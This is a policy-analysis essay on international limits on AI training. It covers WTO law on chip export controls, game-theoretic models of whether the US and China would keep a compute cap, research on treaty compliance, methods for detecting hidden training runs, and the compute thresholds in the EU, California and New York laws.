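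In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Russian restrictions on goods that Ukraine was sending through Russia. It held that judges could decide whether an emergency existed, and found that the conflict between the two countries was one. Russia won because the panel left it to Russia to decide what was necessary, provided the restrictions had a plausible connection to the emergency. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no plausible connection between that and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating Qatari broadcasts. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, because a global surplus of metal was not a serious enough emergency. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body had no members left to hear the case.

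On this reasoning, a club could probably defend cutting off chips to a country where a developer was doing a training run that other governments seriously believed was dangerous. It would have more trouble defending the same penalty against a peaceful country that had simply not passed a licensing law. China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge.

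A club could also use the exception for measures that protect human life or health, which does not require an emergency. Judges would then look closely at how fairly it treated different countries. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. It accepted the aim, but found that the United States had applied the ban rigidly and negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and the revised version survived a challenge in 2001. An AI list would therefore be easier to defend if it used the same criteria for members and outsiders, gave each country a hearing and accepted different laws that achieved the same result. The November rule exempts some chips going to American companies in the five named countries, so it would be hard to defend without the security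 exception.

The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members are the most encouraging precedent. They exempted non-members that could show they met the protocol's limits, and eventually every country joined. But nobody challenged the restrictions in a trade dispute, so no trade panel ever confirmed that they were legal. The protocol was also a treaty, and the main producers supported it early on. A club of regulators without a treaty would have a weaker legal case, especially if the United States or China stayed out.

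The legal risk would also differ from member to member. The United States could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body, but the EU and Japan have promised China, as fellow members of the MPIA, not to do this. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against a Dutch ban on lithography machines or a Japanese ban on chipmaking materials, but not against an American ban on chips.

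## Whether states would keep to AI training limits without enforcement

Trade penalties and blacklists would put little pressure on the United States or China, so whether either country kept to a limit on AI training would depend largely on its own reasons for doing so. Those reasons are much stronger for some rules than for others.

### Rules that states want to follow

In what game theorists call a coordination problem, an agreement only has to settle what everyone will do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather sit together than alone. They may argue over which shop to choose, but once they agree, neither gains by going to the other.

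In a cooperation problem, each side gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Verdier sees this kind of problem, a prisoner's dilemma, in bank capital rules. The ratings below are rough judgements about where the main AI rules fall.

| Rule | What a government gains by breaking it alone | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shared format for safety tests | Very little, and its developers may have to test twice | Coordination |
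| Shared format for incident reports | Little, though it may want to hide an embarrassing incident | Mostly coordination |
| Reporting large training runs | Secrecy about its companies' progress | Mixed |
| Testing before release | Faster launches | Mixed |
| Licensing | Lower costs and fewer delays for its developers | Mostly cooperation |
| Cap or pause | A more capable model than its rivals have | Cooperation |

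A cap on AI training needs something to offset states' incentive to cheat. Non-binding standards should work for shared formats, as they did for the disclosure form companies use when selling shares abroad.

### How quickly cheating must come to light

The prospect of future dealings can be enough to keep states to a training limit without outside enforcement. Suppose the United States and China agree on a training cap and can punish a breach only by abandoning the cap themselves. Each quarter, a government gets a payoff of R = 3 if both keep to the cap, P = 1 if both race openly, and T = 5 if it cheats without the other side noticing. The other side discovers the cheating after k quarters, and both countries then race permanently.

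The outcome also depends on δ, the weight a government puts on the next quarter compared with the current one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff a year away is worth about two-thirds as much as the same payoff now. Permanent restraint is then worth:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

A cheater gets T for k quarters and P from then on, which is worth:

[(1 − δ^k) × T + δ^k × P] ÷ (1 − δ)

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if:

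δ^k ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5. Restraint survives a delay of six quarters (0.9^6 = 0.53) but not seven (0.9^7 = 0.48). If secret cheating is worth 10 instead of 5, the right-hand side rises to 7 ÷ 9 = 0.78, and restraint survives a delay of only two quarters (0.9^2 = 0.81).

| Weight on the next quarter (δ) | Longest delay if T = 5 | Longest delay if T = 10 |
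|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 0.9 | 6 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 0.8 | 3 quarters | 1 quarter |

A government that cares mainly about the near future is therefore a less reliable partner. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American presidential cycle as one reason a country's leaders may not act in its long-term interest.

The payoffs are invented, but the example shows how detecting violations quickly can partly replace formal penalties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an extreme case in which governments could verify compliance almost in real time, so a cheater might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage.

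Even then, if each government expects the other to race, its best response is to race too, so both countries could keep racing even though they would prefer the cap.

### When a breach gives a lasting lead

The calculation assumes that once the cheating is discovered, both countries are back in an equal race. But the country that cheated keeps its model and may be able to use it to develop the next one faster.

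Suppose the cheater gets 2 each quarter after discovery, instead of 1. Restraint then survives a delay of three quarters instead of six:

(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2) = 0.67, and 0.9^3 = 0.73

If the cheater gets 3 or more, it does at least as well after discovery as under the cap, so it gains from cheating even if the other side finds out after a single quarter. The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the honest side can still catch up.

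*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to respond to cheating could shrink during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause. The follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to close the gap if it cheated at the start of the pause. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which would make a secret programme faster. If the follower began cheating after two years, it would need less than six months to catch up.

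In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being workable in month 18.9, because deterring a breach would then require more monitoring than the countries are willing to pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These results are a good argument for restricting chips as well as training, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty partly does.

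In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of discovering a breach in time is enough to deter it, because a government whose attempt failed would lose so much. But a government that misjudged the odds and cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Anyone who thinks a single breach could be catastrophic would want a much higher chance of detection.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. In the main example, a follower that cheats overtakes the leader only temporarily, and the leader is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The shrinking response time therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a government could use it militarily.

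### Fear of a shared accident

A dangerous training run could also harm the country that carried it out. Suppose both governments expect training above the cap to cost each of them 1 per quarter in accident risk, whoever does it. In the original example, T falls from 5 to 4 and P from 1 to 0. Restraint now survives a delay of 13 quarters instead of six:

(4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 0) = 0.25, and 0.9^13 = 0.254

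If the expected loss is more than 2, cheating is worse than restraint even while it stays secret. Each government then prefers to keep the cap as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so the cap becomes a coordination problem.

Roussel and colleagues examine this possibility in a model where racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning the race safely, which they set at 1. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give the following thresholds:

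| Assumptions | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which a country would pause even if its rival raced |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, low technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the winner-takes-all case with low uncertainty, both countries race if the cost is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values, each wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Verification and diplomacy would be most useful in this range because they could persuade each government that the other had paused.

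If one country is ahead in AI, it may be frightened enough to pause while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. This could happen between the United States and China even if both took the risk seriously, because the government that is behind has more to gain from accepting that risk.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But Chatham House, a British think tank, says political leaders are moving away from strict regulation. Both can be true, since a government may grow more afraid of AI while also growing more afraid that a rival will get it first.

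### Is it really a race?

AI development most resembles a race if governments care mainly about relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety therefore becomes less secure if its rival continues. Defeat by a rival also seems more immediate than a loss of control over AI, so both countries spend less on safety than would be best for the world.

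American policy often reflects the view that, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Chatham House says the United States has no reason to restrain its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them itself. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods.

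The best argument that a lead could last is that AI may improve itself. If the first system able to do AI research sped up each later advance, a gap of a few months could grow until the other country could no longer catch up.

American law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that the competition has no end point and that a lead rarely lasts. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without revealing much about its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit AI self-improvement, so rivals would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. In their view, a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer or disable the other country.

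Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence would be self-defeating even if it gave the winner a decisive military advantage. The same assumption implies that a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, and each country would also risk losing control of what it built. They therefore see the situation as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

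In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) liken AI development to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Two countries can both benefit from the same AI models and from preventing dangerous mistakes. The comparison is convincing for commerce and accident prevention, but less so for military AI, where one country's gain can be the other's loss.

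*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, American officials may be overestimating what China would do if the United States slowed down. But Roussel and colleagues note that supporters of racing can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's ambitions are not government policy, although the Chinese government could adopt them later.

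Arbel and Tokson are probably right about most AI competition so far, because rivals have copied major advances quickly. If that continues, a state that broke the limits would gain only a brief lead, and the simple repeated game would be a reasonable guide to how states would behave. But self-improving AI would make a training cap much harder to sustain. Even without knowing which will happen, each government has a reason to race if it thinks a rival might gain a lasting lead.

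Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can become self-fulfilling. AI development could also become less of a race if leaders worried more about an accident that would harm all their countries. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping.

### Do states break treaties on purpose?

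In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) think governments seldom behave as they do in these models, where they constantly weigh whether to cheat. Recalculating the benefits of every treaty would take a lot of time and effort, so officials usually follow the rules they already have. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests and feel some obligation to keep them. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, but they believe deliberate breaches are infrequent.

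Scholars of what is often called the managerial school blame many apparent treaty breaches on unclear language, limited capacity or the time needed for social and economic change. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent must regulate power stations and drivers, which takes money and expertise. These scholars recommend clearer rules, technical help and more transparency instead of punishment.

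A lack of capacity would plausibly explain a small country's failure to run an AI licensing system, but it would be a poor excuse for the United States or China, which have only a few frontier developers to supervise. Ambiguous rules are a more serious problem, because countries could disagree about how to count later rounds of training toward a limit.

Governments can also exploit ambiguity. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required certain radars to be near a country's borders. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its borders, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought the American silence had encouraged it to do so. An AI agreement would need a way to settle such questions quickly, before a government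 interpreted the other parties' silence as permission.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that high compliance often means that a treaty requires little. They compare such treaties to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. They judge cooperation by a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it.

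SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what the superpowers already planned. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that polluters were already prepared to make. If that is right, the protocol's good record of compliance is weaker evidence that its trade penalties worked than it appears.

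A deeper agreement creates more temptation to cheat and so needs a stronger punishment. In one example, two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent can sustain a 5 percent reduction by threatening to suspend the agreement for two periods after a breach. Even a threat to end the agreement permanently could not sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent.

The Washington Naval Treaty, an ambitious arms control agreement of the 1920s, fits this argument. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, although the treaty's limit was 33,000, and Japan secretly broke the rules on a larger scale. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to some of those it detected.

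Some deep agreements have worked without formal penalties. START cut the nuclear delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Downs and colleagues discount this case because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing, so the cuts may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seemed. That is reasonable, but it is hard to prove what Moscow would have done without the treaty.

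It is hard to tell whether a treaty changes behaviour or just attracts governments that already intend to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can do both. Even so, good compliance with an AI reporting rule would be little evidence that states would keep to a training cap. A cap far above anything developers were planning would also be easy to keep, while the limit of 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft would require drastic changes from the start.

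### What studies of treaties have found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested such questions statistically in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They reviewed 224 studies, but only about 82 reported enough detail to combine the results, co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

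In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, the sea or security. For these treaties, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency were not associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

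This finding fits the view of Downs and colleagues better than that of the managerial school, since transparency alone did not seem to help. But it does not prove that adding penalties would make a given treaty work. Enforcement would look more effective than it is if governments accepted it mainly in treaties they already intended to keep, and less effective than it is if they reserved it for the treaties they were most tempted to break.

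Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they contained enforcement mechanisms. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect others to restrict its exports in return, so governments may have reasons to comply that are not in the treaty. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to work better, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement that began with the United States and China.

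The review counted a treaty as enforced only if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty. A US–Chinese training cap backed solely by each side's threat to resume training would have counted as unenforced. The poor record of unenforced treaties is a reason for caution, but many of them cover subjects where governments have little reason to respond to another country's breach by committing their own. A government does not mistreat children at home because another country has violated children's rights, for example, but it might well resume AI training if it discovered that its rival had done so.

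## Whether breaches of a compute threshold can be detected

The threat to resume training deters cheating only if each government can find out when the other has broken the limit. A treaty body would also need to detect breaches, because it cannot penalise a training run that nobody has noticed. The international body in Trager's looser system would too, because a country's published laws would not reveal a secret run.

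Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: checking that known data centres follow the rules, making sure that new chips go only to known data centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third part to fail first as the limit on training gets stricter.

### How the threshold affects what outsiders can see

A larger training run needs more chips or more time. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP:

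10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of that size, so 1,000 chips could finish it in the same time. The table combines this arithmetic with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of data centres that use H100 chips and whose operators make no effort to hide them.

| Training run | Chips needed for 29 days | Power | What outsiders could see |
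|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | About 10 MW | Heavy cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the chips fit in a shipping container |

Cooling is the best visual clue. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers would look out of place on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software identified every data centre above 10 MW from satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. That is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies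 may do better.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check individually. But an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, as do many ordinary businesses. A developer could also keep a site out of a utility's records by generating its own power.

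A developer could make a training run harder to detect by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days, and satellites would probably still spot the site. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take just as long with only 100 chips, and satellites would almost certainly miss a site that small. A lower cap is therefore harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, would need far better detection than the proposals that set the limit at 10^27.

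All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. If the owners of those chips gathered them into large enough clusters, they could carry out 10 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or 1,000 runs of 10^24.

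### What each method can show

Governments would probably combine several methods, because each has different gaps. The ratings of intrusion below are rough judgements.

| Method | What it can show | Available now? | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre registers | Who owns chips and where they should be | Partly, through export records | Low to moderate |
| Cloud provider reports | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Partly, under US export rules | Moderate |
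| Satellite images and energy data | Large sites | Yes | Low for satellites, higher for utility records |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has and, with enough access, what they do | Yes, if the host agrees | High |
| Hardware that records or limits use | What chips compute, or how many can work together | Mostly not | High to install, possibly low afterwards |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Yes | High for the staff involved |

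Registers work best for new chips, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and the memory and machines they require. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Over 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang conceded under oath on December 1, 2026, that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement or refuse to register those at military sites.

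Signals from chips could help keep a register accurate. A "ping-based" check estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of whom Tavenner interviewed, compared ways of locating exported chips. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met their standards, which included accuracy and security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

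The main weakness of a ping is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising chips by differences in their hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

The United States may soon require some form of location check for chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The semiconductor industry's trade association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately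 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would also accept periodic audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems with the Chip Security Act* that an owner could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. Random or short-notice audits would largely fix this.

Reports from cloud providers cover developers who rent chips. Under the November 2026 US rule on rented chips, suppliers must ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to answer, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule counts linked data centres together and covers the company that benefits as well as the direct customer, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI agreement could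 sensibly copy these features. But customer records do not show what a customer computes, and a developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to report it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips have been used for is harder. One approach is "compute accounting", in which the operator lists every job and inspectors rerun a sample on a secure cluster that both sides trust. If the listed jobs are genuine and account for nearly all the chips' time, too little is left for a forbidden run.

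The threshold also determines how complete those accounts must be. A site with 100,000 chips can perform 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. If inspectors account for 95 percent of that, the remaining 5 × 10^25 FLOP is not enough for a run of 10^26 but would cover 50 runs of 10^24. To rule out even one run of 10^24, the unexplained share would have to be below 0.1 percent:

10^24 ÷ 10^27 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

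Koopmanschap and Barten worry less about strict thresholds at known sites, because inspectors can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, have the operator cut the power. Cutting the power would work, but it would also stop all permitted uses.

Better hardware could make such drastic steps unnecessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Each could eventually verify compliance without exposing a developer's models to foreign inspectors. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

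A simpler device would limit how much data can enter or leave a small group of chips. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a group of 128 chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model efficiently. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology. Most of the other methods they studied needed years of research.

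Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Results would depend on how many people knew about a project and how loyal they were. Defectors revealed the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a secret training run might need far fewer staff.

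### Why a fixed number ages

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, but researchers disagree about how quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of a factor of about 6.

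The highest estimate here, about 60× per year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing benchmark score has fallen. This matters for enforcement because a government that breaks a cap may only want to reproduce something others have already built. But the overall figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of ability.

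*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the training run. For very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade. According to Epoch AI, the same research implies an improvement of about 2.2 times each year at 10^23 FLOP, though the experiments used far smaller runs.

If computation needs fall by a factor of g each year, they fall 100-fold in ln(100) ÷ ln(g) years. After that time, 1,000 chips could do in 29 days what once took 100,000:

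| Annual reduction factor | Years until 1,000 chips could replace 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a highly visible project would become inconspicuous within six years. To keep covering the same abilities, governments would have to lower the cap repeatedly, and each reduction would make the cap harder to enforce.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can cause a more sudden drop in the training computation needed. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of an early language model's performance while using about 3 percent of its training computation. The reduction might be smaller for frontier models, but an agreement that left powerful models in use would also leave them available for distillation.

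Developers also improve models after the main training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which is generally more capable. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in the main training run (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)), so a rule that covers only large new runs can miss important changes.

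Some models also perform better when they use more computation to work on an answer. None of the threshold laws that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined places any duty on this use. Monitoring it would be much harder than monitoring training because, as Barnett notes, a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

A fixed threshold can become too strict or too loose over time. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a threshold that once covered only frontier models gradually covers more ordinary ones. Regulators can raise the threshold for a reporting rule, but they have to lower a cap meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability.

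### Thresholds as a first filter, and the alternatives

Some critics reject fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* defends them as a way to identify models that may be highly capable and need a closer look. Used this way, a threshold that catches a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary test. This is a good defence of thresholds for reporting and testing, but a weaker one for a cap, where exceeding the number is enough to make a training run illegal.

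A rule based on capability would avoid some of these problems by testing what models can do. Inspectors would have to check that the developer had given them the right model and not a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in secure hardware that hides the model from the inspectors and the tests from the developer. But the science of testing is immature, and a test near the end of training may come too late to stop the model from being created. Capability tests therefore work better alongside a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

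Governments could also regulate any developer that spends more than a set amount on computing. This would cover spending on post-training and on running models, and auditors already know how to check company accounts. The threshold would easily identify the largest developers, such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But a 29-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 1,000 H100s, which would cost only about $31 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary companies could miss that run, and a secret government project would not publish its accounts.

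The most intrusive option is to regulate research itself, which would slow the algorithmic progress that makes thresholds obsolete. Scher lists 28 ways to support such restrictions, including interviews, international search warrants and automated review of developers' code. He cites a finding that about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

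Researchers may be easier to monitor than their computers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. He guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The approach would become much less effective as AI systems took over more of the research, because people can copy an AI system and run it in secret.

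### What a rival would accept as proof

A national regulator can do much to detect breaches in its own country without new technology. It can demand a company's records, question its staff, search its buildings and station inspectors there permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Such powers would probably be enough to catch most large breaches if the government really wants to limit its own developers.

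A rival has to consider that a country's regulator might be helping to hide a breach. Barnett points out that even a government that has found and registered all its chips must prove this to other countries, including for military sites that it does not want foreigners to enter. The Chip Security Act would do little to solve this problem because it covers chips sent abroad. It could help the United States monitor other countries without helping China monitor the United States.

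China is also unlikely to trust monitoring features in American chips. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that its H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of Chinese monitoring hardware. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend separate devices that both sides have examined. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This could provide evidence about a declared data centre, but it would not detect undeclared ones.

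Governments usually trust evidence from their own satellites and spies more than a rival's declarations, and they can collect it without permission. But they may have trouble convincing other countries if they cannot reveal their sources. This matters more if enforcement depends on many governments restricting trade together than if the United States and China are each deciding whether to resume training.

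For a limit around 10^26 FLOP, the two countries could therefore learn a good deal about each other without a treaty, though neither could rule out a well-hidden site. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require much more access, including short-notice visits to buildings that look like ordinary offices or warehouses. Governments could offer such visits under a non-binding agreement, but a government with something to hide could withdraw the offer as soon as others became suspicious. A treaty could make the visits compulsory. A host might still refuse, as states sometimes have under nuclear agreements, but refusing would itself be a breach.

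## What international AI agreements have achieved so far

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any limit on AI training, so foreign inspectors would have had nothing to check. They had passed national laws, collected promises from companies, signed declarations and negotiated one treaty. Most of these are less than three years old, but they are the most direct evidence of what AI rules countries will accept.

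### Compute thresholds in national law

Several governments already use compute thresholds. A developer may legally cross any of them, but doing so brings extra duties.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict or withdraw their models from the European market. By early December, it had not fined any developer under these rules. The Act covers models that companies offer in the EU, so a model that a company trained and kept for its own research could fall outside it.

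California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold 10 times higher. It covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

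The state's attorney general enforces the law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. The California Legislature's analysis puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU can go much higher. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, its maximum fine would be:

€10 billion × 0.03 = €300 million

California will publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in 2027, so there is little public evidence yet of what developers have reported to the state.

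New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Its requirements take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
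| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; some duties also require $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | Report training runs and safety test results | None in the order itself |
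| China's generative AI rules | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment, filing, labelling | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

### Coordination, imitation or coincidence?

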